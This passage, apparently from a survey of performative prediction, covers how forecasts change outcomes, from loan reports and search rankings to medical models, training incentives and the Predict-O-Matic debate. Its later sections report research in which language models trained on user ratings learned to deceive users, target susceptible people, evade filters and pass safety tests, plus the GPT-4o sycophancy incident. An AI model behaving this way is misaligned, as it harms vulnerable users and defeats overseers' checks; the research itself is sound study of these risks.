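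Leaving the reports out of the analysis doesn't avoid the problem. If reports affect outcomes in the loan example, a model fitted to debt alone is wrong by ten points for the applicant with a debt of 0.5, which is the strength of the effect (0.4) times the change in her report (0.25). In simulations built on census income data, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang found that adding the old reports as an input made forecasts under a new model worse when the data could not separate the effect of the reports from that of the features. Adding them helped when the data could separate the two effects, but only because the simulated records included the reports, which many organisations don't keep.

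### Randomising the report

The most reliable way to create overlap is to randomise. If the bank adds random noise to its reports, applicants with equal debts get different reports, and any systematic difference in their default rates comes from the reports. Kim and Perdomo's omnipredictor relies on such data. The noise doesn't have to cover every possible report, but the bank can learn only about the reports the noise covers.

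Small amounts of noise harm applicants less but are much less informative. Suppose about 20% of applicants default and the bank wants to estimate the slope of the response map to within a standard error of 0.1. The bank needs about 1,600 applicants if the noise has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and about 40,000 if the standard deviation is two points.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang point out that regulation is an obstacle to assigning interest rates at random. Randomness can also come after the report, for example if an employment office draws lots for its last training places. This is enough to measure the report's effect if the report affects people only through the office's decision. It would not work for the invented student, because her score also encouraged or discouraged her directly.

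A developer can sometimes rule out a model without deploying it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method by Jagadeesan and colleagues that starts from a known limit $\varepsilon$ on how strongly the data respond to the model. The developer tests a candidate $\theta'$ on data from the deployed model $\theta$. The candidate's performative risk can differ from this measured loss by at most $L_z\varepsilon\|\theta'-\theta\|$. In the biased-coin example, with the stable model deployed, the candidate $\theta' = 0$ has a loss of 0.25 on the current data. Its performative risk can differ from that by at most 0.05, so it is at least 0.20, which is higher than the stable model's 0.1875. The developer can therefore discard the candidate, provided the assumed limit $\varepsilon$ is right.

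### Performative power

Regulators may want to know how much influence a firm has even if they have no interest in its forecasts. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure in 2022. *Performative power* is the largest average change in people's outcomes that a firm could cause by altering its algorithm:

$$\mathrm{PP} = \sup_{a}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\,\big\|y_i(a)-y_i(a_0)\big\|.$$

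$N$ is the number of people or events that the algorithm affects, $a_0$ is what the firm does now, $a$ runs over the alternative actions it could take, and $y_i(a)$ is the outcome for person or event $i$ under $a$. The formula averages the sizes of the changes, so opposite effects don't cancel. If a new ranking makes half of a platform's viewers watch ten minutes more a day and the other half ten minutes less, average watch time stays the same but the platform's power is at least ten minutes a day. Measuring the effect of any single alternative gives a lower bound on the firm's power.

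According to the survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, under suitable conditions a firm's performative power limits how much it can lower its loss by steering people. A firm with no power can only fit its predictions to people as they are, much as a small farmer has to accept the market price for wheat. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most power, personalised predictions increase a firm's power, and competition between two firms with interchangeable services removes it.

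A search engine's ranking works like a report, since users use it to judge which pages are worth opening. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how much rankings steer clicks, without needing access to the companies' algorithms. They had 85 recruits install a browser extension. For each search, the extension randomly chose an arrangement, such as swapping two results, hiding the advertisements and shopping boxes, or leaving the page unchanged, and applied it before the user saw the page. From September 2023 to January 2024 the researchers collected 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 were usable. About 99% came from Google.

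The table shows the share of clicks that Google's top result lost. The shopping-box rows cover only searches where Google normally shows such a box, about 3% of the total.

| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the top result |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | 44% |
| Moved down two places | more than 50% |
| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Advertisements and shopping box added | 44% |
| Shopping box added, result moved down one place | 53% |
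| Advertisements and shopping box added, result moved down one place | 66% |

Moving Google's top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%. Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt observe that all these rankings are therefore close to performatively stable. An engine that learned from clicks alone would roughly keep whichever ranking it was already showing. Google's order did contain information, though, because its top result drew more clicks in first place than other results did when the extension moved them there.

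The experiment was designed with an antitrust case in mind. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping-comparison service in search results, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2024. Estimating how changes in clicks on a results page affect a rival's business requires knowing how much of the rival's traffic passes through that page. In a hypothetical case from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 80% of a site's search traffic comes from Google, 70% of that arrives while the site is among the top two results, and the average loss is four fifths of the measured 66%. Google could then influence about 30% of the site's traffic.

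Random assignment makes the effect on these users' clicks credible, but applying it to everyone requires more assumptions. The researchers recruited participants personally, so the sample wasn't random, although the Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place demotion in Britain. The analysis also assumes that a rearranged page doesn't change how someone searches later, which is plausible for small, occasional changes that users don't notice. If an engine ranked pages badly for a year, people might scroll further or switch to a competitor, which could make the long-run effect smaller. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of the Commission's investigation, had to stop after a week because the changes made the results worse for users.

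### Cutoffs, and a school system that flags students

When nobody can randomise, comparing people just above and below a cutoff may partly substitute for an experiment. Suppose the bank shows its loan officers only "high risk" or "low risk", with the cutoff at a debt of 0.6. Applicants with debts of 0.59 and 0.61 are nearly identical but get different labels. If default rates rise smoothly on both sides of the cutoff but jump from 22% to 30% at it, the "high risk" label probably raised the default rate by eight percentage points. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity* design.

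This method fails if something else changes at the same cutoff, or if applicants who know about the cutoff adjust their debts to stay below it. It also measures the effect only for people near the cutoff. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang show that the estimate extends to everyone if features and labels have separate effects that add up. But someone deep in debt may respond to a high-risk label quite differently from someone near the cutoff, and we can't tell from the records whether this happens. Mendler-Dünner et al. therefore recommend changing a model in small steps and measuring again after each one.

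They also show that a complicated predictor can reveal its own effect. If the bank reports $0.5x^2$ and the direct effect of debt on default is linear, any curvature in the default rates must come from the reports. This is much weaker evidence than a jump at a cutoff, because a curved effect of debt would produce exactly the same records. The conclusion therefore depends on the untested assumption that debt's direct effect is linear.

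Wisconsin's early-warning system for schools puts students into risk categories by their estimated chance of dropping out. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that if such a system works, its forecasts should both identify the students at risk and be self-defeating. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, using nearly a decade of data. The system ranked students accurately by risk. To estimate its effect, they compared students just on either side of a cutoff between categories. Being flagged may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no benefit.

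Estimates based on a cutoff are often imprecise because they rely on only the students near it. With 1,000 students on each side and a graduation rate near 75%, the standard error is about two percentage points, so an effect of three points would be hard to distinguish from zero. A small effect could be because the help doesn't work or because schools do little with the flag.

The Wisconsin study also argues that individual forecasts added little even though they were accurate, because dropping out depends heavily on a student's school and district. In a hypothetical school where 40% of students drop out, compared with a usual rate of 4% in the state, helping 500 students chosen at random would reach about 200 who would otherwise leave. If a model could only divide the school's students into groups with risks of 38% and 42%, choosing all 500 from the riskier group would reach about 210. The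 same model would score very well across the whole state because it gives this school's students far higher risks than everyone else. Most of the benefit would come from knowing which school needs help.

### Learning from change over time

An outside auditor may have neither an experiment nor a cutoff, but may be able to watch the same platform for many weeks. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, ask when that is enough. Let $x_t$ be what a viewer watches in week $t$ and $u_t$ what the platform recommends. They assume

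$$x_t = f(x_{t-1}) + g(u_{t-1}) + \xi_t, \qquad u_t = h(x_t) + r(u_{t-1}).$$

Viewing depends on last week's viewing and recommendations, and on an independent shock $\xi_t$, such as a news event. Recommendations depend on this week's viewing and last week's recommendations, with no randomness. The auditor wants to measure $g$, the effect of recommendations on viewing.

Because the platform stores and uses its earlier recommendations, two people with identical viewing today can see different recommendations. Suppose two viewers each watch four hours of cooking videos this week. One watched far more than the other last week, so the platform recommends her six cooking videos and the other viewer two. Next week she watches 3.8 hours and the other viewer watches 2.6. If no other difference between them affects next week's viewing, the four extra recommendations added 1.2 hours, or 0.3 hours each.

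Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner prove that this works when shocks occur in two consecutive weeks and the platform responds to them sufficiently. The earlier shock creates differences in recommendations that the platform carries forward. The later shock varies present viewing independently, so people with the same present viewing can have different histories. One shock is not enough in general if the auditor sees only one step of the process, but it can be enough in a linear system if the auditor observes it for longer.

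The comparison is weak because it assumes that older history affects viewing only through last week. The viewer who used to watch more may like cooking more, and an auditor would then mistake the effect of her taste for an effect of the recommendations. The auditor could add her long-term habits to $x_t$, but the more history $x_t$ includes, the harder it is to find people with identical histories and different recommendations.

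Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this trade-off with American avocado sales from 2015 to 2018, where price stands in for the platform's action and sales stand in for viewing. Controlling for one earlier period, they estimate that sales are about 15% lower at high prices than at low ones. When they control for nine periods, 26% of the sample has a history with no high-price case for comparison. Their results support using a short history to avoid such gaps, but the prices were not randomised, so the estimate cannot be checked against an experimental result.

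### Accurate after deployment, and harmful

Hospitals often check only whether a model stays accurate once doctors use it, without estimating the response map. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can pass this check and still harm patients. In its hypothetical example, a hospital wants to spare dying cancer patients radiotherapy that won't help them. It builds a model of six-month survival from past patients and gives radiotherapy only to those with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though it works better on their tumours.

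As an invented example, suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and a 70% chance of surviving six months, treated or not. The others have a 50% chance if treated and a 30% chance if not. The hospital used to treat everyone, so the model correctly learned survival rates of 70% and 50% for the two groups. The hospital now treats only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 60%.

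| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |
| Survival overall | 60% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The *AUC* is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. The policy raises the AUC by widening the gap between the two groups, so the model appears to have improved even though ten more patients in every hundred die within six months.

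A calibration check would catch a discrepancy here, since the model predicts 50% survival for patients who now survive 30% of the time. The usual remedy is to retrain. The retrained model predicts 70% and 30%, which is perfectly calibrated, and its expected squared loss is 0.21, compared with 0.23 for the original model before deployment. It is also stable, because it leads to the same treatment decisions. Every standard measure has improved, but the ten extra patients still die because their treatment has not changed.

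van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a single yes-or-no feature, a past policy of treating everyone or no one, and a new policy that treats only patients whose forecast is above a threshold. They also assume that the mix of patients stays the same. If the forecast is for a good outcome and treatment helps both groups or at least harms neither, the AUC can't fall after deployment. The model does harm if the hospital used to treat everyone and now withholds treatment from a group that benefits. How accurate the model was on old records plays no part in either condition. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, such harmful models could raise the AUC by more than 0.1.

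Under the same assumptions, a change in AUC is informative to someone who also knows the old policy:

| Whom the model selects for treatment | Treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

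A model that selects high-risk patients for follow-up care, like the earlier readmission model, should lose accuracy if the care works. A hospital that withdrew it because its AUC fell would then stop using a model that helps patients. van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, it has not changed outcomes and is therefore useless for decisions. Hospitals rarely treated everyone or no one, so the table cannot replace a trial that randomises whether doctors see the forecasts and compares patient outcomes.

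These cases are constructed, but doctors do use forecasts this way. van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to prevent overtreatment of patients with poor prospects, though they don't claim it has harmed anyone. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies an artificial lung to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. If the technology later improved enough to save them, the hospital wouldn't find out, because the rule would have left it with no recent records of such patients on the machine, and therefore without the overlap needed to correct the rule.

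*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change an outcome from ones that change only how it comes about. Suppose doctors withdraw treatment because of a poor forecast, and the patient dies. The forecast changed the outcome only if she would have lived with treatment, and the hospital's records look the same either way. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. Including those patients restores some overlap between the treated and untreated groups, but doctors who ignore a forecast usually have a reason, such as a patient who looks healthier than her test results would indicate.

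### What a conversation changes

Researchers can randomise conversations far more easily than medical care. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 participants, in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues. Additional training raised the models' persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and different instructions by as much as 27%. When these methods made the models more persuasive, they also tended to make their claims less accurate. A developer who selects statements for their effect on listeners can therefore reduce accuracy without intending to.

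Opinions that people state after a conversation may not affect what they do. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) also measured donations of real money and found that AI systems were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The systems also out-persuaded champion debaters. Giving money is better evidence of influence than answering a survey, but a ratio doesn't show the size of the effect. A threefold improvement could mean raising the average gift from 10 cents to 30 cents or from $10 to $30.

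Reach matters as much as the effect on each person. If a conversation moves people by ten points on a hundred-point scale but only 5% of the public would have it, the average shift across the public is half a point. That figure leaves out the effects of arguments from the other side and of anything participants later tell their friends.

These systems were set up to persuade people, so the results don't give the response map for a forecast. To estimate that map, a researcher could randomise the forecast, telling some depositors that their bank has a 10% chance of a run and others that the chance is 60%. Even this would miss much of the effect of publishing the forecast. A depositor who reads 60% in a newspaper knows that other depositors have probably read it too, and may withdraw her money because she expects them to withdraw theirs. To capture this effect, the researcher would have to publish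 one forecast to all the customers of some banks and a different one to all the customers of others, which could itself cause runs.

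## What a training procedure teaches a predictor to influence

Two developers can use the same loss function and still train predictors that use their influence differently, because what training rewards also depends on where the data come from and how the developers pick the final model. In Hudson's example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without this care and a 20% chance with it. Under squared loss, the best report is exactly 70%, and at that level the unit withholds the extra care. Of these patients, 90% then die, so the report is off by only 20 points and its expected loss is 0.13. A report of 90% would get them the care, but its expected loss is 0.65 because only 20% of them would die.

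The 70% report can have the lowest loss without training leading the predictor to it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced terms for this difference. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave this way more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves this way. In the intensive care unit, the incentive to report 70% is present however the hospital trains its predictor, but some training procedures hide it. A learner may still not pursue a revealed incentive if it is too small or if training happens not to find the behaviour.

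Hiding an incentive does not always prevent the behaviour it would encourage. For example, a recommender with no incentive to change people's tastes will still change some of them by accident. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to rewarding a system for keeping tastes as they are, because good arguments and new evidence should be able to change people's minds.

### Learners that invest in their own future

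Krueger and colleagues built two very small environments, which they call unit tests, where a learner can improve either by doing its task better or by changing its own future inputs. In the first, the learner guesses two random numbers each round. Both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number in the next round will be exactly zero, which makes it easy to guess.

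Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always guesses zero has an expected squared error of 2 per round. A learner that always guesses just over 0.5 for the second number has an error of about 1.25 on that number and none on the first, so its total error is lower.

Gradient descent on each round's loss misses this opportunity. When the learner makes its guess, its guess from the previous round has already fixed the variance of the first number. A higher second guess can therefore only raise the current loss, and the gradient pushes it back towards zero. The benefit of a high guess comes one round later, and no update credits that guess for it.

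Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. A learner that happens to guess above 0.5 has a lower loss in the next round, which makes the outer loop more likely to copy it. The loss function is unchanged, but this selection can reward the learner for changing its inputs.

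The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more than cooperating in the current round. But an agent that always defects earns −1/2 per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it passes the test if it defects. Cooperating suggests that training has rewarded it for improving its own future situation.

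The learners almost always passed both tests without an outer loop, but often failed when trained with population-based training and a large population. Large populations are more likely to contain an unusual learner that gains from its own influence, and frequent selection gives the outer loop more chances to copy it.

The outer loop could favour cooperation even when it selected after every round, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also relies on a correlation: an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round, which raises its current reward. In their example, five agents all cooperate until one switches to defecting. It earns 1/2 while the others earn 0, so the outer loop replaces another agent with a copy of it. In the next round, the copy earns 1/2 because the agent it replaced had just cooperated,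 but the original earns −1/2. One round later both earn −1/2, and the outer loop starts to replace them with cooperators.

A learner can learn this correlation without any outer loop. *Q-learning* estimates the average reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. If the learner's previous moves were evenly split, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so it would defect. But a learner that mostly repeats itself usually gets −1/2 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates. The two estimates can then stay close, and the learner keeps returning to cooperation. Krueger and colleagues saw this in 10 of 30 runs when they started the learner with an invented memory of a bad defection and a first round that followed cooperation. Without that start, it always learned to defect.

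The failing learners resemble the evidential reasoners discussed earlier, because in their estimates the current action counts as evidence about the previous one. This resemblance arose from averaging rewards over a history that their own habits had shaped, without anyone programming a decision theory into them.

### A simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network learned to predict which article a reader would click and chose one for the top of the page. Seeing that article made that type of reader more interested in its topic. It also made them more or less likely to return, depending on how interested they already were. The network could therefore become more accurate either by learning what readers liked or by ending up with readers who were easier to predict.

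The experiment consisted of 20 matched trials with and without population-based training, using 20 learners in each. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, the audience and its interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of one type of reader.

Any recommendation in the simulation changed the readers, and a more accurate system might change them more because it serves them better, so Krueger and colleagues compared learners at equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, the learners from population-based training had changed their readers more than the ordinary learners had, but at low accuracy they had changed them less. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive, which suggests that a test on a weak model may not reveal it.

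They also tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next round for the learner that replaces it, which helps a rival in the selection. Swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level without an outer loop, although a population of ten with selection after every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the news simulation, it barely affected how much the audience changed. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit that setting because the copies become increasingly different and a learner needs to behave differently in each one.

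These early results show that the choice of training procedure can reveal an incentive, but not how often this happens in practice. The agent in the prisoner's dilemma had only one adjustable parameter, and the environments made influence easy to discover. Hudson's later toy experiments also produced manipulation when the training gradient ran through the user's choice.

### From the report to the parameters

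The table shows what each of four common training procedures leads the predictor to report for the intensive care patients described above. It assumes that the old records date from before the hospital introduced extra care and that live accuracy means squared loss after deployment.

| Procedure | Report | Patients who die |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting old records | 90% | 20% |
| Retraining in small steps on new records | Around 70%, on both sides of the cutoff | 70% |
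| Choosing among versions by live accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| Reinforcement learning on live accuracy | 70% | 90% |

When the hospital fits a predictor to old records, the predictor's report affects the patients, but their outcomes don't change its parameters because training is over. The report of 90% is badly wrong, yet these patients do better under it than under any of the other reports.

Retraining uses the new outcomes as training data. While the report is at or below the cutoff, patients go without extra care and 90% of them die, so the updates push the report up. Once it is above the cutoff, only 20% die, and the updates push it down. Hudson notes that gradient descent keeps fluctuating across the cutoff in this example. Near 70%, the upward updates are proportional to the 20-point gap between the report and the 90% death rate, and the downward updates to the 50-point gap between the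 report and the 20% death rate. They balance when five sevenths of the patients go without extra care. On average 70% of patients then die, which matches the report, so the predictor would pass a calibration check.

In retraining, a report influences the recorded outcomes, which then affect the parameters. Each update treats those outcomes as fixed, though, so it leaves out the steering term. Retraining can therefore lead to harmful reports, but it doesn't favour a report because of what it causes.

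Selection by live metrics can teach a predictor to influence outcomes. Suppose the hospital has three versions of the predictor that report 20%, 70% and 90%, and it tries each on real patients. Their expected losses are 0.58, 0.13 and 0.65, so the hospital keeps the one that reports 70%. All three could have been trained on fixed records, with no gradient passing through the doctors' response. The predictor's influence on the doctors affects training only when the staff compare live results and discard two versions. If the staff compared survival instead of loss, they would keep the version that reports 90%.

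This is population-based training done by people, and it can continue for years without anyone thinking of it as training. Hudson lists economic competition as another source of such pressure. If hospitals buy whichever product is most accurate in live use, the market selects for predictors that make patients' outcomes easier to forecast, even if no vendor intends it.

Reinforcement learning makes the selection inside the training run. The predictor draws a report $p$ from a probability distribution $\pi_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$, the doctors act on it, and the patient's outcome determines a reward $R$. A standard way to improve the average reward is to follow

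$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(p)\big],$$

which makes reports with high rewards more likely. Since the reward comes after the doctors have acted, it includes whatever the report caused. If the predictor starts by choosing equally among reports of 20%, 70% and 90%, the average loss is about 0.45, and only the 70% report does better. Its probability therefore rises, although neither the predictor nor its developers have a model of how doctors respond.

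### Language models before and after human approval

A language model usually goes through more than one of these procedures. In the first stage, it learns to predict the next word of existing text by minimising

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

The words $w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}$ come from the document, so even if the model gives most of its probability to the wrong word, the next prediction still starts from the right one. The model's outputs cannot change the text it is scored on, so this stage is like fitting old records. Newer documents may include text that earlier models wrote, which creates the retraining loop described earlier, but the text is still fixed during the training run.

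Later stages of training use the model's own writing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. After further training on good example answers, the model writes responses to prompts, and reinforcement learning makes highly rated responses more likely. Training can then favor opening sentences for what they make possible later in the response. Murphy, a co-author of an early experiment on steering in fine-tuned language models, expected such training to make models look further ahead because it scores whole passages instead of one word at a time.

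Who gives the rating also matters. A paid rater usually judges a response to somebody else's question, and the model knows nothing about her. A user rates a response about her own life after it has affected her, and she may have told the model a lot about herself.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what models learn from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to be safe, and repeated the following cycle until the ratings stopped improving:

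1. The current model talks with simulated users, played by other language models, for one or two turns.
2. The simulated users give some replies a thumbs up and others a thumbs down.
3. Training makes replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely.

The conversations were of four kinds, with about 128,000 different openings in total. In each kind, a harmful reply could earn a better rating than an honest one.

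| Conversation | What users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish and leave out the dangers |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice, such as whether to try smoking | Advice after which they made the choice and enjoyed it | To omit the drawbacks, so that more users made the choice |
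| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

Williams and colleagues report that harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles and became more extreme as training continued. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The advice conversations come closest to performative prediction, because the model's advice changes what the user does, and the user's experience then changes the rating. However, the simulated users always enjoyed the harmful choice, which Williams and colleagues say is unrealistic.

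### Finding the susceptible users

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad replies. This is implausible for therapy-style chats, where many people would prefer good advice, so Williams and colleagues divided those users into two groups. Some had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful wishes. The rest seemed independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the susceptible group, the model learned to encourage harm with them and behave properly with everyone else. It did this even when nothing explicitly stated that these users were gullible.

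A small group can have this effect because a model that recognises its members can treat them differently without losing approval from everyone else. Suppose independent users approve of 70% of honest replies and 10% of harmful ones, while susceptible users approve of 20% of honest replies and 90% of harmful ones. If 2% of users are susceptible, the model gets 69.0% approval by being honest with everyone, 11.6% by giving everyone harmful replies, and 70.4% by giving harmful replies only to susceptible users. A company watching the average would see a gain of 1.4 points, which looks like a modest improvement. If it read 100 randomly chosen conversations, there would be a 13% chance that none involved a susceptible user.

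Standard tests were little better at detecting the harmful behaviour. Training on user ratings often left scores on two sycophancy tests and one toxicity test unchanged, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the scores matched the original model's. Williams and colleagues also mixed in ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total. This improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy chats, so the model looked safer than it was.

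Filtering was more effective. GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it judged harmful from the training data. In the booking conversations, this stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather. Both the filter and the user were less likely to catch this than a false booking, which the user would have discovered at the airport.

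Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. The model nearly always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing, even though its training had not involved written reasoning. They interpret this as a kind of motivated reasoning that training produced, but they caution that such text may not reflect how the model reaches its answers. An auditor who relied on the text could conclude that the model's replies were intended to help the user.

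The experiments can't show how often this would happen in a real product, because they used simulated users, who often rewarded the harm that the study was designed to detect. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators about whether their answers were correct. That supports the general mechanism with people, though with much lower stakes and without the targeting.

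### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A real product had a milder version of this problem in 2025. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

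According to OpenAI, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users can favour agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the shift toward flattery larger. OpenAI also found that the model's memory of past conversations made flattery worse in some cases, but found no evidence that it does so in general.

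OpenAI then tried the updated model on a small number of users, and their ratings and usage looked good. Most of its other tests looked good too, but none of its pre-release tests measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update. User ratings therefore influenced the model twice, first as a reward during training and then in the decision to release it.

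This account is valuable because outsiders rarely learn how a company trained a particular model, but it is the company's own early diagnosis of several changes made at once. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the user ratings, so readers can't tell from the account how much of the flattery the ratings caused. A flattering answer could also earn approval without changing anyone, since many users may already have liked flattery. The incident shows that training rewarded the model for users' reactions, but it is weaker evidence that the model learned to change what users believed or wanted.

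OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the incident, said that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should discourage advice that users like today and regret next month. But a longer horizon also rewards a model for changing its users in lasting ways, including ways that make them easier to satisfy. In the experiments of Krueger and colleagues, rewarding learners over a longer period was one of the things that revealed their incentive to change their own inputs. Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harm when they trained over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was unstable, so the result is weak evidence that better methods would be safe.

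### Could a predictor choose its own prophecies?

Some researchers worry that a sufficiently capable predictor would steer events even if training had never rewarded it for that. Abram Demski's parable of the Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary machine that answers any question about the future, popularized debate about this. In the story, an intern points out that several answers might each come true if the machine gave them, so the machine would have to choose among them somehow.

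The online post *Predictors as Agents* argued that a predictor would choose whichever answer gave it the best score. In the post's example, two colleagues distrust each other, and one asks the predictor what the other will do. If he reads that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If he reads that she will support him, he makes peace with her, and she supports him. Either forecast comes true once he has read it. The post said the predictor would probably choose the forecast whose outcome was simpler to predict, and warned that some self-fulfilling forecasts might be terrible for people.

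The author later added a note saying that this argument was wrong. Suppose the machine announces denunciation with probability 70% and support with probability 30%, and whichever it announces comes true. Its new training data then contain 70% denunciations and 30% support, which matches what it already predicts. Training may teach it to describe either outcome in more detail, but does not push it to announce support more often, even if support is much easier to predict.

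In the terms used by Krueger and colleagues, the incentive is present but hidden. If $p$ is the probability of announcing denunciation, the machine's expected logarithmic loss on the choice between the two outcomes is

$$-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The expected log loss is 0.61 at 70% and would fall to zero if the machine always announced the same outcome. But an update that takes the data as given has zero gradient at every $p$, whereas reinforcement learning on the same score would favour certainty.

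Chance can still produce an outcome that training does not reward. If the machine learns from only 100 new cases at a time, the share of denunciations shifts randomly by around five percentage points per round, and eventually one outcome takes over completely. If the machine adopts the latest share each round, denunciation has a 70% chance of taking over, the same as its starting share, regardless of which outcome is easier to predict. The colleagues could therefore still end up as enemies, but by chance rather than because training favored an easy forecast.

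John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, gave a different reason to doubt the original argument. To choose a forecast for its effects, a predictor needs information about which forecast it is about to make. He argued that it would lack this information while it was still working out the answer, and would have no reason to treat itself differently from anything else in the world. Evan Hubinger replied that training favours simple models, and that the simplest model of a world containing the predictor would reuse the predictor's own machinery to represent it. Even if Hubinger is right, his reply only explains how the predictor would get the information it needs to choose forecasts for their effects, not why it would use that information to lower its loss instead of just answering the question.

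Lukas Finnveden argued that if a model's predictions affect the outcomes used to train it, training will favour a model that finds self-fulfilling answers, because it will do well. A model that learns only from data it can't affect, and is then frozen, probably won't behave this way. Demski added that a predictor and its users can reach such answers together without deliberately searching for them. If a user tends to do what the machine predicts, her behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its next prediction makes her behaviour more regular still.

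Hudson names two ways in which even a frozen predictor might steer outcomes. Training might produce a model that searches possible reports and chooses the one with the highest expected score. On historical data, this gives the same answers as honest prediction, because no report changes the outcome. Once people act on the model's reports, the same search will find reports that raise the expected score by changing the outcome. A model might also learn some other habit from historical data that leads to steering once its reports affect outcomes.

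Training on old records can't distinguish a predictor that reports what it believes from one that picks the report with the best expected score. The two will behave differently after deployment, so a predictor might still steer outcomes even if training never rewarded steering. But without that reward, we lose the reason to think that training would specifically favour the second kind.

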